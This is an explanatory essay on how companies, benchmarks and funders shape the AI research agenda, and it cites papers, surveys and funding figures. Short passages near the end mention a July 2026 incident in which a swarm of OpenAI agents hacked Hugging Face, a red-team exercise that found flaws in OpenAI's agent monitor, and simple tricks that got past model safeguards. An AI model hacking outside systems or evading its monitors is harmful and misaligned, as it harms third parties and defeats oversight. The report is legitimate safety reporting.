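In proportion to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on false answers, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, and the searches were crude. For example, a medical paper counted only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "hospital" or "clinician". Safety and reliability made up a larger share of company research (16%) than of university research (12%), which suggests that companies don't avoid the subject altogether. The sample could include only published work, so a company that studied addiction and kept the results to itself would look the same as one that never studied it.

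Managers can also change a research agenda by moving people. Two creators of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. A Financial Times analysis, reported in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, found that by July 2026 Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year. Fortune (2026) reports that three of them, including Nobel laureate John Jumper, left for Anthropic. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

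OpenAI closed a team in October 2024 that had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for human-level AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and Fortune (2024) reports that his staff moved to other teams. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and a reorganisation can take people off a topic without anyone forbidding it.

### Access to data and models

The Perspective article *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies have an advantage older industries lacked. A chemical company had to set out to measure its pollution, whereas a social media company records what its users see and do as part of running the service. It therefore holds most of the evidence a regulator would want and decides who else may see it.

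Most of the article's examples come from social media, where academics had fairly free access to data in the mid-2010s and then lost it. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even researchers who keep their access usually have to delete any post the platform has removed from their datasets, so they undercount the most harmful material.

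Companies also choose their partners. For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to it, and every experiment needed its approval. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had taken 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the study was running. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its smoke. Meta had an obvious reason to act against harmful content around an election even without a study, but the measures reduced that content during the study, and the papers' reviewers did not know about them.

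The article's complaint about statistical thresholds is less persuasive. Meta's researchers once used a lenient threshold when reporting that Facebook was good for well-being, while the election project used a strict one for possible harms. As a result, a fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left Facebook did not count as significant, although it would have passed the lenient threshold. But the two papers appeared 14 years apart, and a study that tests many outcomes at once should use a stricter threshold because some results would otherwise pass by chance.

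AI products are easier to examine in one respect, because anyone can type questions into a chatbot and record the answers. But outsiders cannot see what millions of other people asked, or what they did next. Anthropic has a tool called Clio for analysing users' conversations without exposing who they are, but Strauss and colleagues point out that it covers only people who use the company's own app, not the businesses that build products on its models. They want companies to give approved researchers secure access to usage records. Users may reasonably object, since people tell chatbots things they would not want researchers to read. The Perspective suggests that independent boards should decide who gets access, and that researchers should work with the most sensitive records inside closed facilities, as they already do with US census records.

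### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper for FAccT with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, learn from more web text than anyone can check for bias, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

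That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also wrote to a group of Google colleagues, criticising how the company treated women and minorities. In early December, Google replied that it would not meet her conditions and that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing her message to the group.

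Google said that Gebru had resigned, but she said that it had fired her for objecting to censorship. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Some of Gebru's colleagues said that the company rarely enforced the two-week rule. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

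Writers who cite the case tend to simplify it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru "after refusing to retract published work", but the paper did not appear until March 2021, three months after she left. The two sides agree that Google did not want its name on a paper that criticised a technology it was building, and that it was prepared to lose the head of its ethics team over it. This is the point that matters most for agenda-setting. Dean's objections to the literature review may have been fair, but the conference's own reviewers also had the paper, and it was their job to deal with such faults.

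The attempt to suppress the paper failed because the dispute made it famous. Gebru went on to found her own research institute. The effect on people who stayed at Google is harder to see. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, internal documents leaked around that time show that Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult the policy and public relations teams on certain topics.

### Stricter review at DeepMind and OpenAI

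In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research (summarized in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

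According to the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind responded that the rules save researchers wasted effort by telling them early on which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This kind of commercial secrecy slows the whole field but doesn't necessarily hide harm. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more serious allegation from researchers, that the company had held back work showing its own models performing worse than others. They said it had also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which suggests that its reviewers wanted to avoid trouble as well as protect Google's lead.

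In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. WIRED's evidence came from four anonymous sources, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of the team members who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", as eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* recounts. Gizmodo reports that he now works for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

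OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he was not asking them to avoid hard subjects. In a message quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, he wrote that OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", which people expect to take responsibility for outcomes. This could be read as a call to solve problems as well as describe them, but an economist with a gloomy forecast might take it to mean that she needs a solution before she can publish it.

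Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how review worked inside OpenAI. (Transformer is an AI news publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a large funder of AI safety research.) An anonymous former employee recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The former employee said that most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right, and that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but suspected that this would be harder now.

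The former employee added that researchers learned to avoid projects they did not expect to pass review. Any leaked list of rejected papers would therefore understate the effect of review. This avoidance is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision.

### When companies publish bad news

Companies reply that they often publish findings that embarrass them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models to write malware, run recruitment scams and manage networks of fake accounts for political campaigns. It also said it expected such abuse to continue as models improved. No law required it to publish this, and a company interested only in its image might have kept quiet.

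Strauss and colleagues, who discuss the report, object that companies' disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and hardly ever with harm from ordinary, profitable use of their products. A report on scammers shows the company policing misuse, but a report that its chatbot makes lonely customers lonelier would be more damaging to it. Transformer goes further and calls some corporate warnings "safety-washing", in which leaders say the technology could be catastrophic, which makes it sound powerful, and then present themselves as the people to build it safely.

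Both objections have some merit, but the second leaves no way for anything a company publishes to count in its favour, because it takes silence as hiding the risks and candour as advertising them. A fairer test would compare how company review treats favourable and unfavourable findings of similar quality, but outsiders can't do this without knowing what companies did not publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals require companies to get outside ethical approval for experiments on people, and perhaps to register them in advance. Registration would at least let readers count the experiments that were never published.

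### Selection or influence

If researchers with company grants publish fewer criticisms of AI companies than their colleagues do, the money may have changed what they wrote, or the companies may have chosen people who already thought well of them. The figures would be the same in either case. Bak-Coleman and colleagues faced this problem when they studied social media research. They found that industry ties were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how platforms themselves function. One would expect this pattern if companies wanted people to blame users, but the team could not show that money had led anyone to switch from one topic to the other.

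Selection can bias a field even if every researcher in it is sincere. Their Perspective calls this "industrial selection" and gives an example from medicine. Drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that a class of drugs was safe and effective. Those researchers and their methods then became prominent, without anyone having to change their mind. Selection also needs a different remedy from influence, because disclosing who paid can warn readers about a biased author but does nothing for the researchers who never got a grant.

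*I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, found that papers with company involvement at top AI conferences averaged 115 citations over five years, 202% more than the average of 38 for papers without it. But the companies might simply have hired the best people. Yue therefore identified 3,965 researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, and compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year with company teams and with university teams. This comparison holds talent, reputation and general interests nearly constant. The gap shrank to between 12% and 44%, depending on the statistical model.

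Selection therefore explains most of the original difference, and it may also explain the citation gap that Gnewuch and Ruas found. Yue attributes the rest of the original difference to what companies provide, such as computing power and data, because this remainder was larger at companies that published more research.

When the same people worked with company teams, their papers were also 53% less likely to fall under medicine, 74% less likely to fall under biochemistry, and more likely to be plain computer science. This is some of the best available evidence that working with a company affects what a given researcher studies.

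Even so, Yue's study does not settle whether company money affects research. Joelle Pineau, one of his examples, worked for Facebook while she was a professor at McGill University, and she tended to do her healthcare projects at McGill. If she took each idea to the employer it suited, Facebook may not have changed the overall mix of her research. Yue therefore calls his main estimate a conditional correlation. Most of the people he studied were also senior, with enough bargaining power to protect their university work, which a doctoral student on a company fellowship may lack. The study's subject labels also cannot distinguish a paper that praises a company's product from one that attacks it.

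The ideal study would randomly assign researchers to companies and universities, but nobody will run it. A more practical study would compare what researchers published after narrowly winning or narrowly missing a company grant. Companies would first have to share their lists of rejected applicants.

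## What AI research papers reward, who writes them and what researchers worry about

Researchers who have no company funding and don't answer to company lawyers still have to get their papers accepted. For a doctoral student in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, the most important places to publish are the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. She learns what reviewers like from the papers they have accepted and, without being told what to study, picks a project she can write up in the same way. Within a few years she is reviewing other people's work by the same standard.

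Agre encountered a standard of this kind when colleagues told him to answer a philosophical objection by writing a better program. Such a standard is a bias that nobody in particular directs, which Debnam wanted to distinguish from covert control. It is also easier to study, because the papers are public.

### What highly cited papers praise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by what each presented as desirable in research.

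Performance, which usually meant a better score than earlier methods, came up in 96% of the papers. Generalization, meaning that a method works on more than one dataset or task, came up in 89%. Building on past work came up in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

The team also looked at how authors justified their projects. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no need outside the research community, and 17 mentioned one without connecting their work to it. The other 15 made some connection, but the team judged it rigorous in only four of them. Ninety-eight papers mentioned no possible harm, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video.

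Some of these results were almost inevitable. Anyone who proposes a method has to explain what is new about it and show that it works, and chemists presumably praise novelty and evidence too. The lack of discussion of harm is more informative, at least for the papers on faces.

Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the field defines its values in ways that concentrate power. Efficiency is their best example, since 84% of the papers praised it but only 15% valued methods that need few resources. Most authors wanted efficiency to build something bigger. But a method that halves the memory a model needs also helps an academic with four GPUs. A paper's wording is good evidence of what its authors think reviewers want, but much weaker evidence of who benefits from the work.

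The team's figures on company ties are easy to misquote, because the paper's introduction puts a count of authors' employers next to a count that also includes funding. The four series are:

| Papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author at any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| An author at, or funding from, any company | 45% | 79% |
| An author at, or funding from, a large technology company | 21% | 66% |

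All four rose steeply. They describe the most cited papers, so they overstate the presence of companies in the field as a whole.

### Whether papers have changed since 2019

NeurIPS began asking authors about the wider effects of their work in 2020, so the 98% figure describes the field before that change. Authors now fill in a checklist that includes a question about positive and negative effects on society. *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI fitness coaching, reproduces the checklist's instructions. The conference rejects any paper without the checklist, but generally not for answering "no" or "not applicable".

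Authors can therefore meet the requirement without much thought. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of how researchers test models that predict survival times, justified its answer by calling the work "a deep benchmark analysis" and named no effect on society, good or bad. It may have had none to name. The conference's guidance accepts that many papers are foundational and asks authors to point out harms where there is a direct path to them. A recount today would probably find far more than two papers in 100 that mention harm, but each mention would be less informative because the question is compulsory.

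*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) came closest to repeating the original study. The researchers used word lists to look for ten values in the abstracts of 226,600 computer science papers from 2013 to 2022. Authors in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, which fits the earlier result. The method cannot test the finding on harms, because authors seldom discuss harms in an abstract. Birhane and colleagues had also warned that automatic methods find the values people express in stock phrases and miss the subtler ones.

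In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) trained software to classify 101,919 papers posted on arXiv from 2014 to 2024. About 12% had a main research question about society, a broad category that includes healthcare and misinformation as well as fairness and safety. They found no clear trend in this share over the decade. The number of such papers must have grown a great deal, since the field did, but public alarm about AI does not seem to have changed their share much.

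### Benchmarks

Authors usually show performance with a benchmark, a dataset with a scoring rule. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) reports that government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning after the disappointments of the 1980s to find out what their grants were producing. Benchmarks therefore began as a way for funders to steer research.

They also helped researchers a lot. One rich institution can pay for collecting and labelling the data, and everybody else can use it. Speech recognition researchers, who had been getting results about twice a year, could test an idea every hour. A newcomer with a better score is also hard to ignore, which is how AlexNet became well known for its results on ImageNet.

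The drawback is that everyone works on what the test measures. Koch and colleagues studied this using data from Papers With Code, a catalogue that researchers at Facebook created and volunteers helped to fill. They measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median for a research task had been rising since 2015 and was 0.60 by 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing, where researchers more often built datasets for their own tasks.

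Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses recorded across the catalogue. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded solely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Researchers also often measure progress with datasets made for other tasks. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose.

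Koch and colleagues suggest that a small elite shapes the field's agenda in this way, but they say that proving it was beyond the scope of their study. Datasets may be popular because they are good, and only a few institutions have access to some of them, such as driving logs from self-driving cars. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so in this case the company let its staff publish a criticism of corporate influence.

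Their count ends in June 2021, so it cannot show who makes the leading benchmarks in 2026. Firms' growing lead on benchmark scores does not show this either, because a firm's model can get the best score on a test that someone else wrote. Many standard tests of the early chatbot years came from outside the large firms. The Allen Institute for AI helped to make HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense, and Dan Hendrycks led the work on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while he was a student at Berkeley. OpenAI, however, made GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

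### Tests that claim to measure general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects more to the claims people make for benchmarks than to benchmarks themselves. Its title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

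The complaint is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users say it measures. Early benchmarks covered a narrow job such as transcribing speech, so people could check whether the test resembled the job. Researchers came to treat ImageNet as a measure of vision in general, and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, as a measure of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can measure such general abilities, and that the makers of these tests chose tasks largely because the data were convenient. Treating the tests as general measures makes a high score look like progress towards general intelligence, and makes work on problems that no famous test covers look like a side issue.

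*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI safety tests, collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. A single underlying score explained about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. The tests evidently share something general, but the result doesn't show that this is understanding or that it carries over to a hospital.

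### Safety tests that follow general capability

Ren and his co-authors, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides this general capability. They ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety test, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

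| Test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | The model copes with questions written to fool older models | 82% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to another model's | 62% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists users' tricks for getting past its safeguards | −31% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

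About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company that trains a bigger model will raise its scores on these without doing any safety research, and can then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They use the word more narrowly than Transformer, whose definition covered executives' warnings about their own products. Tests of bias had fairly low correlations with capability.

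A high correlation does not make a property unimportant. A model that gets fewer facts wrong is safer for a patient to consult, whatever caused the improvement. But if the next, larger model will make fewer errors anyway, researchers might do more good on problems that growth leaves alone or makes worse. Knowledge useful for weapons is one that gets worse. (The WMDP score also follows capability very closely, but in reverse, so no company can improve it just by building a bigger model.)

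The paper is also unusually frank about how topics come to count as safety research. It describes the decision as "often sociological rather than scientific" and says that work by well-known safety researchers gets the label by default and that applicants use the label to attract grants. This criticism comes from inside the field, but the Center for AI Safety has a stake because it helped create WMDP. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small, so the correlations may differ among the leading models of 2026.

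### Who writes the papers

If a field's members set its standards, different members might set different ones. There are few good figures on who works in AI research. Some of the more recent ones come from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of 4,260 researchers by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL). Of those surveyed, 81% were men and 18% were women. Among those who named a country, 25% worked in the United States, 29% in the European Union, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 17% of the sample, but without China and India, the 45 others accounted for only about 7%.

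The respondents were a sample of volunteers. The team recruited arXiv authors and wrote to them in English, which probably explains why so few respondents came from China, one of the largest producers of AI research. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the respondents, although Akcigit and colleagues found that most AI researchers in the United States work outside universities. The UCL paper has no figures on race, and its sample provides little information about the staff of particular companies.

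Cost and visas keep some people out of AI research and its conferences. Koch and colleagues note that poorer institutions may be unable to build a large dataset, and a respondent to the UCL survey complained that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs". Canada refused visas to many African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. In 2025 the conference added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some people had trouble getting into the United States.

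The easiest way to examine whether a different mix of researchers would choose different problems is to compare disciplines. Markus and colleagues found that 35% of papers by teams that included a social scientist or humanist centred on a question about society, compared with 8% of papers by computer scientists alone. The gap remained after they controlled for year, subfield, team size and paper length.

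Selection could explain much of this apparently strong support, as it could with company money. A computer scientist who wants to study elections will look for a political scientist to work with. The method is also a little circular, because Markus and colleagues assigned people to disciplines by the subjects of their earlier papers, so a computer scientist who often wrote about politics could count as a social scientist.

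The trend over time is harder to reconcile with the claim. In 2014, teams of computer scientists alone wrote 49% of the sentences about social concerns, and by 2024 they wrote 71%. The share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 26% to 4%. Computer scientists took up these subjects without bringing in collaborators from those fields, and they may still ask different questions than those collaborators would. Someone trained in machine learning is likely to treat misinformation as text to detect, while a political scientist might ask who pays for it.

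### What the UCL survey found

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to know whether the most prominent voices on AI risk represent the views of AI researchers. They found 165,226 people with papers posted in four AI categories of arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis includes 4,260, about 4% of those invited. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

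The main question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended and drew 3,718 answers. After topic-modelling software proved unhelpful, one researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, which the team refined into 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper doesn't report a measure of agreement between coders, though Birhane and colleagues did in theirs.

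No single worry dominated, and the most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or roughly 126 people. Karanam reports that this percentage was about the same in universities and industry, so company researchers do not seem to share the preoccupation with existential risk that some of their executives voice in public.

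O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. But the number depends on how the coders divided the answers. They coded alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One answer under disempowerment foresaw the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which many people would call an existential risk. All five categories together make up at most 12% of answers, and probably less because some answers had several codes. Combining categories also raises the totals for other worries, since nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

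The figures for the central topics of AI ethics were also low, at 4.5% for bias, 4.0% for privacy and 1.3% for environmental harm. Anyone who would stop studying extinction because its figure was 3.4% would have much the same reason to stop studying discrimination.

Most respondents also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting AI research priorities, and two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. But only 9% thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier official survey.

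### Whether women and men worry about different things

The UCL team predicted that marginalised researchers would have different priorities from other researchers. The prediction came from feminist sociology, where Sandra Harding and others have argued that people's position in society affects what they notice, so people on the margins may see problems that others overlook.

About 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of men. The team compared many categories across several groups, which will produce some differences by chance, but with roughly 670 women and 3,000 men, this gap is too large to dismiss as chance. Women were also more likely to say that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups.

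If everyone had named bias as often as the women did and nothing else had changed, it would have risen from eighth place to fourth, but 92% of the women named something else. Opinions about the technology divided researchers at least as sharply as gender did. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) inevitable, 2% worried most about hype, compared with 10% of those who did not.

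Researchers also do not necessarily study what they worry about, and the team did not compare respondents' answers with their research topics. Women may be more common in subfields that deal with bias, in which case their work could have led to their concern. The survey modestly supports the prediction for gender but does not test it for race.

### Why surveys of probability look so different

For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%.

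These results are compatible with the UCL ones. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, but is almost certain it will spread misinformation during elections, may well name misinformation as her greatest worry. If every researcher answered as she did, nobody in the UCL survey would name existential risk, and the median probability of extinction in the other survey would still be 5%.

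The formats also prompt people differently. People answer an open question with whatever is already on their minds, so it misses dangers they would take seriously if reminded of them. Asking for a probability of extinction makes everyone consider it, including people who have hardly thought about it and will give a round number. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as forecasters, though they are not trained to forecast, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. These are reasons to distrust the precision of the 5%, but not to treat it as zero. The open question cannot provide a better estimate, since respondents were not asked for a probability.

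The UCL survey is more useful for learning what researchers would bring up at a public meeting, but someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing a catastrophe needs a probability, however rough. A 5% chance that everyone dies could justify a large effort even if almost no researchers rank that risk first.

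## Research institutes outside industry and who pays for them

Researchers who want to study AI without working for a company can join an institute funded by donations, grants or taxes. Some of these institutes document present harms and press for rules against them. Safety non-profits test whether advanced models could do severe damage, and several governments have run their own testing institutes since 2023. All of these institutes can study questions that a company would rather avoid, but they still need funding, and for some questions they need a company to give them access.

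### Public-interest institutes

The researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society in New York in 2014, with early money from Microsoft, where she worked. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google started AI Now at New York University in 2017. In London, the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decisions in Europe. In 2021, a year after she left Google, Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors.

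People at these institutes interview workers, read contracts and court records, and advise legislators. They seldom have access to the inside of a company's systems, so they look for other ways to study them.

In 2020 AlgorithmWatch asked volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them. Posts with pictures of women in bikinis or underwear were 54% more likely to appear in their feeds, and pictures of food or landscapes were less likely. The sample was small, and Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed. But Facebook had the complete records and had not published its own comparison. The next year it complained that the add-on broke its terms of service. AlgorithmWatch shut the project down because it feared a lawsuit it could not afford. Facebook denied threatening one.

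### Safety non-profits

METR, in Berkeley, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive their overseers. Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to work even if a model is working against its developer. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers wrote most of the paper on safetywashing, also campaigns on extinction risk.

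METR's best-known surprising result comes from a randomised trial of 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the developers believed they had worked faster, according to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Companies that sell coding assistants had little reason to pay for such a trial. The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is out of date, but the finding that people misjudged the effect of tools they were using has probably lasted better.

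Safety non-profits also investigate accidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood was one of them. That autumn METR published the results of another joint exercise, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

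### Government institutes

Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced AI around the time of the AI safety summit in November 2023. The British one, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started without any legal power to demand access to companies' models. Companies give it access by agreement, sometimes before release.

In May 2024 the British institute reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five models it had tested. Companies publish tests of their own safeguards, but they don't usually show how rivals' safeguards stand up to the same attacks. But the institute identified the models only by colours, so the public couldn't tell which companies had made them.

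Government institutes also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the institutes have had trouble keeping people. He hopes regulators will later hire the experts that philanthropies are training now.

### How much money each kind receives

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the best-known funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year. AI receives a minority of this money, because Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on global health and farm animal welfare.

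METR, a safety non-profit, lists donors including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, employees of the trading firm Jane Street and several pooled funds. Coefficient Giving, which people often assume pays for every safety non-profit, is not named, though the list ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. METR's first large grant came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a fund connected to the TED conferences, which backed METR together with the research organisation RAND (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

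Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar Network, have formed a public-interest coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Members must give to at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*. Much of the money will therefore go to organizations that do no research on AI systems.

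The coalition made its first grants in May 2026. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) reports that AI Now and DAIR received $500,000 each and that Data & Society is leading a $3 million programme called AI Civics. It lists nine organisations as receiving $500,000, while Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026) lists twelve. A separate Granted AI article lists $2 million for AI Now among the initial grants.

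| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, for "navigating transformative AI" | over $205 million | January 2024 to late 2025 | Transformer |
| Coefficient Giving, to Redwood | $36 million | November 2025 | Smith |
| All donors, to METR | about $71 million in commitments | six months to August 2026 | METR |
| Humanity AI, whole pledge | $500 million | five years | MacArthur Foundation |
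| Humanity AI, first grants | over $18 million | May 2026 | Granted AI |

Coefficient Giving's AI grants and the Humanity AI pledge each come to roughly $100 million a year, but individual institutes on the two sides have received very different amounts. Redwood's grant was 72 times as large as DAIR's, and METR raised almost four times as much in six months as Humanity AI gave out in its whole first round.

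The grants may cover different numbers of years, and DAIR has other donors. Testing advanced models is also expensive because it requires engineers who could earn industry salaries. Still, a public-interest institute could use $36 million to, for example, pay lawyers and researchers to follow a benefits system through the courts for several years.

Governments are the hardest funders to compare. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Both figures are start-up money and do not show what the institutes spend now. Some government money also goes to the non-profits, since the British institute supports METR and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. Company spending is the largest gap in the record. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all employ safety researchers, and without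 knowing what the companies spend on this research, nobody can work out what share of it happens elsewhere.

The donors overlap too. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also supports METR. The public-interest bodies also receive money that originated in the technology industry. Packard's fortune came from Hewlett-Packard and Omidyar's from eBay, and the Mozilla Foundation owns a company that earns most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

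### Safety funding and shares in AI companies

Until 2026, the money for AI safety came largely from older technology companies, above all Facebook. Donors and institutes now expect much of the next round of funding to come from people who own shares in the companies the institutes test.

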